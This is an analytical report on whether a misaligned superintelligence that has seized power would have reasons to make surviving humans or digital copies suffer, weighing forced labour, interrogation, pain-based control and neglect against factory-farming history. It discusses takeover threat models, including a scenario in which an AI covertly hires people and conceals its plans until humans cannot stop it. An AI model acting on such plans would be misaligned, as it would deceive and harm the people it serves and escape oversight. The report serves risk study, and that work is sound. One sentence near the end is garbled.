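# Whether a superintelligence would have instrumental reasons to make preserved humans suffer

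## What the question asks

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including planning, science and persuasion. It is misaligned if it has goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Most people who write about misaligned superintelligence ask whether it would seize control of the world and whether anyone would survive. A few instead suppose that the AI has already taken control and that some people are still alive, and ask whether hurting those people would help the AI achieve any of its other goals.

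The term "preserved humans" covers living people, in shelters or on what remained of the Earth, and digital copies. A digital copy is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. The term also includes copies that sit in storage until the AI runs them. Living captives can suffer, but it is less clear whether digital copies could. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on worst-case outcomes from AI, published Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (the "s" stands for suffering) in 2023. DiGiovanni accepts that digital minds might suffer according to some theories of consciousness, but calls the position philosophically controversial.

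### Ends, means and side effects

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it helps the agent reach another goal. A side effect is harm that results from pursuing a goal but doesn't help achieve it.

A woman whose final goals are a secure home and time with her children has an instrumental reason to file her tax return. Filing gives her neither, but a fine would put both at risk. The headache she gets from filling in the form is a side effect. If software could do the form for her, she would use it and not miss the headache. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) also uses the example of tax returns in *The Superintelligent Will*, because people file them quite reliably without feeling any drive to do so. An AI could likewise pursue a subgoal with great persistence and no passion.

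An AI might cause suffering in three ways. It might want suffering for its own sake, which would be cruelty in the ordinary sense. The evidence on that comes mostly from experiments on present models. It might use suffering as a means, in a plan that would fail without it, as when it threatens to hurt someone. Or it might cause suffering as a side effect, as factory farming does. A farm that could get the same eggs from hens that felt nothing would lose no income.

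DiGiovanni's guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk has a slightly different typology: "incidental" suffering is a side effect, "agential" suffering is intentional, and "natural" suffering happens without any agent's involvement. The agential class includes both cruelty and tactical harm. This report separates them, because only an agent that uses suffering as a means would look for a more efficient method that avoids it. Strictly speaking, only tactical harm involves an instrumental reason to make people suffer. But the question also covers side effects, because an AI with an instrumental reason to do something painful to people, and no concern for them, would do it, and the distinction would make no practical difference to the people who suffered.

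### Why anyone would still be there

A superintelligence indifferent to humans might well kill everyone. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this case in *But why would the AI kill us?*. The biosphere holds energy that an AI could burn. Surrounding the sun with energy collectors would freeze the Earth, even if the AI never touched it. Humans who had built one superintelligence could also build another, which gives the first a reason to get rid of them.

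The opposing argument is that sparing people would take almost none of an AI's resources. Ryan Greenblatt estimated how much in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025 by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. By takeover he means that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, other than through deals with humans that the AIs largely keep. He expects them to expand their industry so fast that the by-products, such as boiling oceans, would kill people by default. An AI could prevent this by putting people in shelters. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Delay matters because the universe is expanding, so AIs that start later can reach fewer galaxies. Even so, he puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources that the AIs would eventually control.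 Keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth.

Keeping people alive would take so little that a weak motive would be enough. The AI might care slightly about people, or another party, such as an alien civilisation it expects to meet, might offer it something in return for keeping them alive. Greenblatt puts the chance that some such motive exists at about 85%. He also sees about a 20% chance that a small motive would fail anyway, because the AI is impatient, because several AIs are racing and none can accept the delay, or because an otherwise brilliant system never gets round to such a low priority. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and a small chance that the AI actively wants people dead, he estimates that a takeover would kill about 50% of living people in expectation and carry about a 25% chance of human extinction. These figures are one informed person's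 judgement, and he describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

Greenblatt counts as dead anyone the AI copies without consent who would still object on reflection, and anyone it alters in ways the person would find as bad as death or worse. His estimate of deaths therefore includes some of the preserved humans this report is about, so the chance of captivity cannot simply be the remaining 50%.

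A billionth of everything within an AI's reach could still be a whole galaxy. An AI that was only mildly fond of humans might well prefer some other use of that galaxy to sparing a few billion people. Greenblatt's argument depends on the AI setting aside a minute share of its resources for things it mildly values, however rich it becomes. People often behave this way, as Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, pointed out in the discussion beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*. He estimated that sparing humans would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about 100 dollars a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on causes they barely care about. Nobody knows whether an AI's preferences would work the same way.

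Soares, replying to Greenblatt under the name So8res, is unpersuaded. He argues that a weak preference about humans would probably get distorted, so that something other than people as they now exist would satisfy it best. If existing people did satisfy it best, he adds, the result "probably wouldn't be pretty". He finds the idea of an AI selling stored minds to aliens too specific to deserve high odds, and he expects most versions of it to involve a step that most people would call death. At best, he thinks, humanity would end up as something like zoo animals. *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that extinction is overwhelmingly more likely.

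John Clark Levin, answering Greenblatt in 2026, also expects more deaths, about 89% given a takeover. He thinks people would fight back, and an AI strong enough to win would have little reason to stop halfway. But he thinks a tiny remnant might survive in zoo-like conditions. He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its options as coolly as the one Greenblatt describes, since current systems that defy people have often behaved in ways closer to delusion or malice. This doubt also affects the question of suffering, because every argument about instrumental reasons depends on the agent choosing its means sensibly, and an erratic one could do harm that served no purpose.

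So preservation is somewhere between a remote possibility and a fairly likely one, and nobody in this dispute rules it out. Christiano concluded that because keeping people alive would take so few of an AI's resources, "even tiny preferences one way or the other" will settle what happens to them. Even a slight use for captives could matter for the same reason. If keeping them takes a trillionth of the AI's resources, a use for them has to return only a little more than that to be worthwhile.

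### Whether suffering could be useful at all

The general sceptical argument draws on two of Bostrom's theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence's only final goal might be to calculate more decimals of pi. Most goals of that kind do not refer to suffering, so an AI with such a goal would cause suffering only as a means to that goal or as a side effect of pursuing it.

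The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. Making others suffer is not among them. An AI might still have a reason to do so in particular circumstances, but agents in general don't have a reason to cause suffering as they do to acquire matter and energy.

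The rest of the argument is about efficiency. A capable agent chooses the best means it can find, and a more capable agent has more means to choose from. Humans are slow, fragile and take a lot of resources to feed, which makes them poor instruments for almost any job a superintelligence might have. Soares compares them with horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived and which are still around because some people like them. He thinks an AI that could rearrange matter well enough would rather take a person apart and build something better from the pieces. Even if a human were the best tool for some job, pain would usually add nothing to the work, and an agent that didn't want pain for its own sake would have no reason to use resources to cause it.

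If this is right, the danger should shrink as AIs become more capable. *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues this on the grounds that a weaker artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have to use people much as people use animals, "and the using is where the suffering comes from", while one far beyond humanity could do without them. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, one commenter went further and said they could think of no realistic scenario in which an AI would have a motive to produce suffering. They thought an AI was also unlikely to produce a great deal of it by accident.

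David Althaus and Lukas Gloor gave the general reply in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), arguing that an AI with no concern for suffering would accept it in return for "even the slightest benefit" to its objectives. Their argument holds if even one possible use of suffering is worthwhile, and nobody has to predict which one. People tend to underestimate how quickly the chances of many unlikely events add up. If seven proposed uses each had an independent 2% chance of being worthwhile (numbers chosen for illustration), the chance that at least one was worthwhile would be 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%.

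The uses are surely not independent, however. Technology that could easily replace humans in one task could probably replace them in most of the others, so the uses would tend to fail together. If either all of them worked or none did, the total would be 2% again. An AI indifferent enough to accept suffering for the slightest benefit would also avoid it for the slightest saving. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether the painful way of doing something ever takes the fewest resources, once the effort of designing an alternative is counted.

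The answer depends partly on what the AI wants. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep checking that there really are 32, because each check makes it slightly more certain and it has no better use for its resources. Such an AI would have resources to spare for marginal projects of every kind, and some could involve people. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have to weigh each project against making more paperclips, and it would reject most marginal projects.

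Althaus and Gloor find some weak support in history. Natural selection is indifferent to suffering, and it produced many animals that suffer. The comparison fits a limited optimiser better than a superintelligence, because evolution could only modify existing nervous systems in small steps, while a superintelligence could presumably design a painless alternative.

The sceptic's argument is weakest where another party cares about the humans. A superintelligence could try to influence that party by threatening people it values, and no machine could replace those particular people. The sceptic therefore needs a separate argument against threats, beyond the one that covers uses where a better tool could replace humans.

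### A few captives and astronomical numbers

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. Kaj Sotala gave essentially this definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*. Althaus and Gloor instead require the suffering to be significant relative to the suffering one should expect in the future anyway, or at least the part of it that present choices could affect.

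A few captives would not come near either threshold. Even if an AI kept all of the roughly eight billion people now alive and treated them terribly, there would be fewer victims than the roughly 70 billion land animals killed for meat in 2020 alone, a figure given in DiGiovanni's guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk. It would still be among the worst things ever to happen, and falling short of the definition would hardly matter to the victims. But Althaus and Gloor's illustration of an s-risk involves 10²⁵ unhappy beings, more than a million billion times the present human population.

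Digital copies could connect the two. Living people multiply slowly, whereas one scanned brain could run on any number of machines for as long as the energy lasted. How many copies an AI ran would depend on what it wanted them for. One might be enough to get a single fact from a single person, but if every further copy added a little more of something useful, the AI would have no obvious point at which to stop.

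DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction. He argues that s-risks are improbable because there is no direct evidence for them and because most intelligent agents would have incentives to shape the future around other goals. He still thinks they are worth working on because they would be so bad and so few people try to prevent them.

### Four questions for each proposed use

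The answer depends largely on circumstances and on the resources each use of preserved humans would require, so each proposed use needs to be examined separately, mainly by asking four questions.

1. What purpose would the treatment serve, and would a superintelligence that already held power still have that purpose?
2. Does the purpose need humans, or would any capable mind or machine do?
3. Does it need felt suffering, or only something that goes along with suffering, such as obedience, information or the outward appearance of pain?
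4. Is there a cheaper substitute, counting the cost of developing it?

Soares's horses are a convenient test case. A carter in 1890 needed a horse or another strong animal to move goods because there was no engine to do it. The work did not require the horse to suffer, although whipping used some pain to make it work, and overwork caused much more pain that was of no use to anyone. The overwork ended when engines became a cheaper substitute, which did not require people to become kinder.

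Answering "no" to one question does not always help the victims. If a purpose requires minds but not human ones, the AI may spare humans and make something else suffer. If it requires humans but not their pain, the pain is a side effect, and the AI will stop it only if preventing it takes fewer resources than tolerating it, or if the AI cares enough to use the extra resources.

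## Forced labour, obedience and information

Most people who have held captives wanted work from them. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) notes that for most of human history, most labour was obtained by force or the threat of it. So there is plenty of evidence about when coercion is profitable for employers.

### Effort and care

In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, the economic historian Fenoaltea (1984) distinguishes work that mostly takes effort, such as hauling ore, from work that mostly takes care, such as pruning vines. A frightened person can haul ore quickly, and an overseer can see at once when they slow down. But fear doesn't make anyone prune more carefully, and the damage from bad pruning may not show until the next harvest. Fenoaltea's model therefore predicts pain as an incentive in work that takes effort and ordinary rewards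 in work that takes care. He uses it to explain patterns of slavery and emancipation in antiquity and the Americas.

The silver mines of colonial Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, fit the pattern well. Unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled pick-men at the seam were all free. The gold mines of the Colombian Chocó, where unusually many slaves gained their freedom, are also consistent with it. The gold lay in loose deposits near the surface, and Fenoaltea points out that extracting it took more care than effort.

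Acemoglu and Wolitzky built a mathematical model of the bargain between a coercive employer and a worker with no savings. The worker chooses an effort level *a* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that the job succeeds. If it succeeds, the employer pays a wage, and if it fails, the employer can punish the worker. The worker could also run away to a life elsewhere worth *ū*. To discourage this, the employer invests in "guns", *g*, which stand for measures such as guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favour the employer. A worker who refuses the job anyway suffers *g* and ends up with *ū* − *g*.

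Each extra unit of guns makes refusal worse by one unit, so the employer can cut the wage for success by one unit and still keep the worker. The employer owes that wage only when the job succeeds, so the expected saving is *a*. A sensible employer goes on adding guns until the next unit costs as much as it saves:

η χ′(*g*) = *a*

Here χ′(*g*) is the basic cost of one more unit of guns, and η scales that cost according to conditions such as whether slavery is legal. One more unit of threat saves the employer an average of 0.9 units of wages if the worker succeeds nine times in ten, but only 0.5 if the worker succeeds half the time. Coercion and hard work therefore rise together. Coercion also rises with the value of the output and falls when workers have better alternatives.

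In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of forced labour, workers with worse alternatives face more coercion, and preserved humans would have no alternatives. But the coercion works as a threat, and a threat that everyone believes rarely has to be carried out. Employers in the model see only whether a worker succeeded, not how hard they tried, so they punish some workers who tried hard and were unlucky. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that with perfect monitoring, no punishments would occur in equilibrium. A superintelligence that watched its captives constantly might come close to that. The captives would still live in fear, but the AI would gain nothing by hurting anyone who complied.

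In the model, coercion also gives workers a reason to be less productive, because a worker who becomes more productive for the employer faces more coercion. Workers therefore avoid learning skills that are useful only in that job, and have an incentive to sabotage the employer's equipment. This explains Fenoaltea's pattern without relying on the psychology of fear. How much sabotage matters depends on the value of the property a worker can damage. Fenoaltea estimates that in the American South in 1860 each slave worked with about 200 dollars' worth of property that carelessness or malice could ruin, roughly a quarter of an average slave's price. In a Roman vineyard, the improvements to the land that one slave could tend cost about five times as much as the slave. A hypothetical chip factory that cost 20 billion dollars and employed 2,000 people would have 10 million dollars' worth of buildings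 and equipment per worker.

### When a captive's work is worth having

Fenoaltea mentions in a footnote that there is no point in owning people who produce no more than it takes to keep them alive. A captor also has to guard them, so forced labour is worthwhile only if it produces more than upkeep and guarding use, and more than a machine could produce with the same resources.

Suppose, for illustration, that a captive produces 100 units of value a day, and costs 30 to feed and shelter and 20 to guard. The captor gains 50. If a machine that does the same job costs 60 a day to build and run, the captor would gain only 40 from it, so the captive is more profitable. If the machine costs 10, the 50 units spent on keeping one captive could instead pay for five machines, which would produce 500.

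A captive who yields a profit of 50 is worth using alongside machines while factories can only build so many machines a year. Once the AI can turn raw resources into machines freely, keeping a captive means giving up the output of several machines, because the captive uses up energy, land and materials that could go into building them. The argument from comparative advantage doesn't apply then. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains from having a secretary because her own hours are limited and employing the secretary doesn't use them up.

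The comparison changes if the AI already keeps people for some other reason, such as the weak preference Greenblatt thinks it might have. It then uses resources on their upkeep, and on most of their guarding, whether they work or not. If putting them to work took only 5 more units a day for tools, supervision and the extra food that hard labour requires, forced labour would use 5 fewer units than the 10-unit machine. So the people most likely to end up working for an AI are those it keeps for unrelated reasons, though only at jobs that a human does as well as a machine. A superintelligence that could shelter billions of people would presumably have few such jobs.

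Digital copies can't run away and don't eat, so they need almost no guarding and only computing power to keep them running. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) discuss Bostrom's worry that, in a world where most minds are copied brains that work constantly, anxious or unhappy minds might turn out to be more productive than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on economic pressure happening to favour well-being. The worry seems serious for a competitive economy in which copied brains are the best workers available. But a superintelligence could presumably run better workers on the same computers, and it would then have no use for the copies' labour.

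Sotala and Gloor also report an argument by West, who describes people as "not evil, just lazy". He argues that people are cruel when cruelty is the easiest way to get what they want, and that industrialisation reduced the demand for forced labour because machines worked better. This is broadly right, but machines have sometimes had the opposite effect. The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, removed the seeds from cotton far faster than people could. This made it profitable to grow much more cotton, which people still had to plant and pick. The enslaved population of the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860, in large part because of cotton. A machine that does one step of a job can make human labour at the other steps more valuable, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model more valuable output leads to more coercion. Machines therefore permanently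 remove the condition for forced labour only when they do every step better than people.

### While an AI still needs human hands

An AI that took power early might still depend on human labour, much as planters with cotton gins still relied on enslaved people to pick the cotton. It could do all the thinking, but it would need people to repair power lines, run chip factories and build the first robots.

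Current measures suggest that machines are taking over desk work very quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the leading model, Claude Fable 5, at 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced an upgraded version with improvements in coding, reasoning and vision.

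Employers still have reasons to prefer people for some of this work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them as it would grade an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models scored 65% on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models had met the group's standard for employees.

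A superintelligence would by definition do nearly all of this better than people, so the figures are mainly useful as a guide to the order of events. They all concern work on a computer, and there is much less evidence about physical work. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the RoboDojo robotics benchmark, which is weak evidence on whether robots could keep a power station running without people. Even an AI that could design excellent robots would need existing factories to make the first ones, so it would probably depend on human workers for a while, though nobody knows whether that would last months or decades.

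The AI might not have to hurt people to get that work. *Instrumental Convergence*, another page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book, describes an imagined scenario in which the AI hires people to do small, separate, innocent-looking tasks. It keeps each of them unaware of the others until it has supply chains and factories entirely under its own control, and it hides what it is doing until people can no longer stop it. Although the scenario is imagined, the incentives behind it are fairly ordinary. An AI that can do skilled work online can earn money, and people who think they have a normal job have no reason to call the police, as they would if they were threatened.

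Persuasion would have similar advantages over pain, and might produce better work. Someone who believes they are helping to cure a disease or defend their country will often work harder than someone paid by the hour, and will take care without supervision. Deception is riskier because the worker may find out, though this is less likely if the worker knows only a small part of the plan.

If the AI becomes independent before it takes power, it never has both the ability to enslave people and a need for their labour. But *Instrumental Convergence* also gives a reason why the AI might have to act sooner, which is that humans might build a rival superintelligence. An AI that seized power before it had robots would badly need the labour of a population with nowhere to go and no police to protect it. This is the strongest argument for expecting forced labour under a superintelligence, because in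 Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, *ū* and η would both be low and the value of output would be high, and each of those increases coercion.

Even here, pain would be useful for only some kinds of work. An electrician who maintains a power grid or an engineer in a chip factory does careful work beside very expensive equipment, so the AI would do better to keep such people rested and cooperative. People who clear rubble or dig trenches would be in more danger of mistreatment, much as the ore carriers at Potosí were treated worse than the pick-men. The AI might not have to threaten anyone explicitly. If it controlled the food supply, it could offer food as payment for work, and people would accept because the alternative was hunger. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention evidence that coerced labourers often receive incomes close to those of comparable free workers, so decent rations wouldn't show that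 the arrangement was voluntary.

An AI that depended on forced human labour would also want to end that dependence, because people who run its power stations can switch them off. It would presumably put much of the labour into building machines to replace the workers. That would limit how long the suffering lasted, but the workers would not necessarily be safe once the machines arrived.

### Obedience

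An AI that no longer needed workers might still want to stop people from interfering. Soares argues that an AI would have a reason to kill everyone because people might build a second superintelligence. An AI that spared people would have to remove that danger another way, and confinement would be enough. People without computers or factories can't build a superintelligence however much they resent their captor, so the AI wouldn't need to break their will. Confinement works equally well whether the captives are comfortable or miserable, although comfort takes resources that an indifferent AI might not provide. Punishing some captives as an example to others would add little if none of them could do any harm.

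Altering brains directly would be more thorough. Researchers have steered animals in this way for more than twenty years. Sanjiv Talwar and colleagues, in *Rat navigation guided by remote control* (2002), implanted electrodes in rats' brains. They directed the rats by stimulating the areas that receive signals from the whiskers, and rewarded correct turns by stimulating a pathway involved in pleasure. The rats even crossed brightly lit open spaces, which rats normally avoid, although the method used no pain.

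Controlling everything a person does would be much harder than steering a rat. But an AI that could do it could presumably also make the person content, and contented captives should need less guarding than frightened ones. This would be a terrible thing to do to someone, and Greenblatt counts the worst alterations as deaths, but it wouldn't require the person to suffer.

### Making people talk

Captors also hurt people to get information. An AI in the middle of a takeover might want a password, the location of a missile submarine, or the names of people building a rival AI. These secrets would lose most of their value once the AI was firmly in control.

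Nobody can ethically run a controlled experiment on torture, so the evidence comes from the records of real interrogations and from studies of milder stress. Most of it suggests that torture is a poor way to get reliable information. The US Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2014 that the harsh methods the CIA used on terrorism suspects after 2001 had not been an effective way to obtain intelligence or cooperation. It found that several detainees had made things up. The CIA disputed the conclusion and maintained that its programme had produced useful intelligence. The neuroscientist Shane O'Mara argues in *Why Torture Doesn't Work* (2015) that pain, fear and lack of sleep impair the brain systems that retrieve memories, so even a prisoner who wants to tell the truth may get it wrong.

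*Torture and the Commitment Problem* (2016), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely, describes a different problem. A prisoner who knows something will talk only if talking makes the torture stop, but talking proves that he knows things, which gives the interrogator a reason to continue. If he stays silent for long enough, he looks ignorant and the interrogator has a reason to give up. To get results, the interrogator would have to promise to stop once the prisoner talks, and threaten to continue for as long as he stays silent, even if he seems to know nothing. Both are hard to believe. In Baliga and Ely's model, this greatly reduces the value of torture and can make it worthless.

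A superintelligence might do better than a human interrogator. It could quickly check answers against everything else it knew, and it might be able to make binding promises that people can't. The strongest case for torture is probably a password, because the AI could test it in a second and lying would achieve nothing. But ordinary criminals get passwords by trickery every day. For an AI far better than humans at persuasion and at finding flaws in software, pain should rarely be the best option.

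Reading the brain directly would make testimony unnecessary. Jerry Tang and colleagues reported an early version of this in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023). After about 16 hours of training on each volunteer, their decoder could recover the gist of stories the person heard or imagined in a scanner. Volunteers had to cooperate, and they could defeat the decoder by thinking about something else. A crude brain reader might therefore give a captor a reason to force people to cooperate. A scan detailed enough to produce a digital copy would not, because it would have to contain the person's memories, although finding a particular one might be difficult.

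The AI could also talk to the copy. It could restart the copy from the same state as often as it liked, try a different approach each time, and compare the answers. A copy that believed it was chatting to an old friend would probably reveal more than one in pain. An indifferent AI might try thousands of approaches, including frightening ones, but it would be looking for whatever worked, and pain has a poor record of getting information out of people.

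### Pain as a control signal

A serious objection to all this is that pain can't be such a bad tool if so many animals evolved it. Sotala and Gloor point out that something like pain guides behaviour in a wide variety of animals, and suggest that it might be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that built worker robots or lesser minds might then give them pain too, if that were the most efficient way to make them do what it wanted. Sotala and Gloor call such minds suffering subroutines.

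The surgeon Paul Brand's work with leprosy patients supports their view. Leprosy destroys the nerves that carry pain, so patients injure their hands and feet without noticing. In *The Gift of Pain*, written with Philip Yancey, Brand describes an attempt to build a replacement for pain, using sensors in gloves and socks that gave a warning when pressure became dangerous. Patients ignored sounds and lights. When the team used electric shocks instead, patients switched the system off whenever they wanted to do something that would trigger a shock. To work, the warning had to hurt and the patient had to be unable to turn it off.

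But Brand was adding a signal to people whose other motives he couldn't change. An engineer who builds a mind from scratch can decide how much weight a damage signal gets, and may be able to make it override everything else without making it unpleasant. Whether this is possible depends on what suffering is. If any strong signal that pushes a mind away from something counts as suffering, a painless substitute would be hard to find. If suffering needs something more specific, such as a particular kind of self-model (a view Sotala and Gloor attribute to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger), then many control systems could work without it. Sotala and Gloor treat the question as unresolved.

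Sotala and Gloor also think that such minds might feel fear and pain but hardly any joy. They draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and relationships over time. A superintelligence running a command economy might want its workers to avoid damage but care little whether they made friends.

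The AI would have to work out a painless design only once. If this took effort equal to a million workers' output and the AI meant to build a trillion workers, it would come to a millionth of a worker's output for each. Even so, an AI indifferent to suffering would make the effort only if the painless design also worked better or took fewer resources to run. An AI that cared about suffering might still refuse if the delay would sacrifice too much else that it valued. Sotala and Gloor imagine one that wants as much happiness as possible and accepts Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. It might send out colonising robots with suffering subroutines rather than wait for a better design.

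None of this gives an AI much reason to use preserved humans. They can already feel pain, which could matduring an early period of forced labour, before the AI has had time to design anything better. But human pain evolved to protect the body. It continues after the warning has served its purpose, and it makes concentration difficult. An AI that could design its own workers would have no reason to accept these drawbacks, whatever it decided about the workers' feelings.

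## Cheap captivity and neglect

Captives who did no work and knew nothing useful could still suffer if their keeper thought preventing it wasn't worth the resources. Industrial animal farming is a precedent. Few farmers want their animals to suffer, but preventing the suffering would usually make food more expensive.

According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data, people slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals in 2024. That was 1.85% more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) roughly estimates that 74% of the world's land livestock, or about 23 billion animals at any one time, live on factory farms. In the United States, where the records are better, the share is about 99%. Fish farms might add another 111 billion animals, though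 the true figure could be from 39 to 216 billion.

### Why farmers chose cages

Cages for laying hens became popular in the 1950s. Alberta Farm Animal Care's *Creating and Housing the Modern Laying Hen* explains that stacked cages made better use of space and let farmers spot the hens that laid poorly. They also kept birds away from their own droppings, which reduced disease. *Welfare Issues and Housing for Laying Hens* points out that consumers and governments wanted cheap, safe food after the Second World War. The new housing also protected animals from predators and bad weather. Despite these benefits, the overcrowding was bad for the hens.

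Matthews and Sumner (2015), in *Effects of housing system on the costs of commercial egg production*, measured how much farmers saved, using accounts from a commercial farm that kept the same breed of hen in three kinds of housing on one site. Each hen in the ordinary cages had 516 square centimetres of space, less than a sheet of A4 paper. "Enriched" cages gave each hen about 50% more space, with perches and nests. The third system was an aviary, where hens lived without cages.

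| US cents per dozen eggs | Ordinary cages | Enriched cages | Cage-free aviary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 42.5 | 41.7 | 43.6 |
| Young hens | 14.8 | 14.3 | 22.1 |
| Labour | 1.9 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Energy and other running costs | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Land, buildings and equipment | 5.8 | 12.0 | 16.2 |
| Total | 67.0 | 75.6 | 91.3 |

Eggs from the aviary cost 36% more than eggs from ordinary cages, or about two cents per egg. Little of the extra money went on feed. Most went on the building, on rearing young hens that could cope with an aviary, and on paying people to pick eggs off the floor. Some of the gap was probably due to size, since the ordinary cages held about 200,000 hens and the aviary only 50,000. The aviary wasn't better for hens in every way, since it lost 13.3% of them by the end of the laying period, compared with 4.8% in the ordinary cages.

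Two cents matters little to someone making an omelette. But a farmer whose eggs cost 36% more to produce, and who had to sell them at the same price as everyone else's, would probably go out of business. Under those conditions, a farmer doesn't have to be unusually callous to put hens in cages.

Breeding has done similar harm to chickens raised for meat. In *The Welfare Footprint Framework can help balance animal welfare*, Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues (2025) estimate that slower-growing birds spend at least 33 fewer hours in intense pain than the fast-growing breeds most producers prefer. Each extra dollar per kilogram of meat spent on higher standards would prevent 15 to 100 hours of such pain.

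### Whether efficiency would end it

Sotala and Gloor report West's hopeful prediction about farming, which is based on his view that people are lazy rather than evil. Factory farms exist because they are the most efficient way to produce meat. If growing meat from cells became more efficient, people would close the farms out of the same laziness. West also thinks that most people will make a small effort to reduce suffering, and that technology will keep reducing the effort needed.

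Investment in cultivated meat, as producers call it, has dried up because of high costs, slow regulation, sceptical consumers and difficulty scaling up, according to The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026). Food Engineering's *Cultured Meat Faces Old and New Obstacles* lists seven American states that have banned or suspended it, often to protect farmers. But Bambridge-Sutton's *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?* (2026) reports a consultancy's view that its price is nearing that of ordinary meat, partly because the liquid that feeds the cells has become cheaper. West could still turn out to be right about meat, but later than he hoped.

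The history of eggs is harder to reconcile with his argument. Greater efficiency made things worse for hens at first, because feed with added vitamins let farmers keep them indoors all their lives. Conditions have since improved for many of them, even though cage-free eggs cost more to produce. The Takeout's *Chick-Fil-A Swore To Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026* reports that nearly half of American eggs now come from cage-free hens, up from a tenth in 2012. It credits demand from companies such as McDonald's, and ten states have also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. The change happened because enough people cared, which fits West's point about small efforts much better than his point about efficiency.

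Even small costs can delay a reform. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* describes a leaked draft of a European law that would phase out cages and end the routine killing of male chicks. The European Commission estimates that the two measures together would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg. The estimate is low partly because only about a third of the EU's hens still live in cages, and those cages are already enriched. Yet the draft would give existing producers 12 years to convert, and it could still change before the Commission publishes it.

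The argument also doesn't show that the most efficient tool will always be one that can't suffer. Engines would have replaced horses even if horses felt nothing, because horses are slow and get tired. The replacement just happened to be a machine that can't suffer. West accepts that his argument isn't conclusive, and Sotala and Gloor note his example of future computer games full of characters who can suffer. West has since become more worried that suffering might be useful.

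His argument also works differently for preserved humans. Someone who wants a burger may not mind whether it came from a cow, so a substitute can end the cow's suffering. An AI that wants to preserve humans can't meet that goal with a substitute, so efficiency would mainly affect how it kept them.

### The letter of preservation

Greenblatt's case for survival depends on the AI caring slightly about people, or having some other weak motive to keep them alive. An AI with such a weak motive might do very little for them. If it wanted only for humans to exist, it could provide shelter, air and food while ignoring boredom, loneliness and non-fatal illness.

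A superintelligence would save almost nothing by neglecting the humans it preserved. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. An AI that had surrounded the sun with collectors could give everyone now alive ten times the energy they use today with about half a trillionth of the sun's output.

An egg farmer has competitors, but an AI that had taken over the world might have none. It could spend half a trillionth of its energy on the captives' comfort without endangering itself, so even a faint concern for them might be enough to make it do so. Without any such concern, it would have no reason to spend even that much.

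*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about a future in which AIs keep humanity alive but hold nearly all the resources, is more optimistic. It argues that a superintelligence could easily provide good infrastructure and medicine, because its only real constraints would be matter and energy. Once it set aside some of both for humans, it would have no reason to run their world badly. However, the essay assumes that the AI cares at least a little how people's lives go, much as humans might care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. One reader objects in the comments that "we don't get to choose what existence means". An AI could really want humans to exist and still have a very different idea from ours of what counts as existing.

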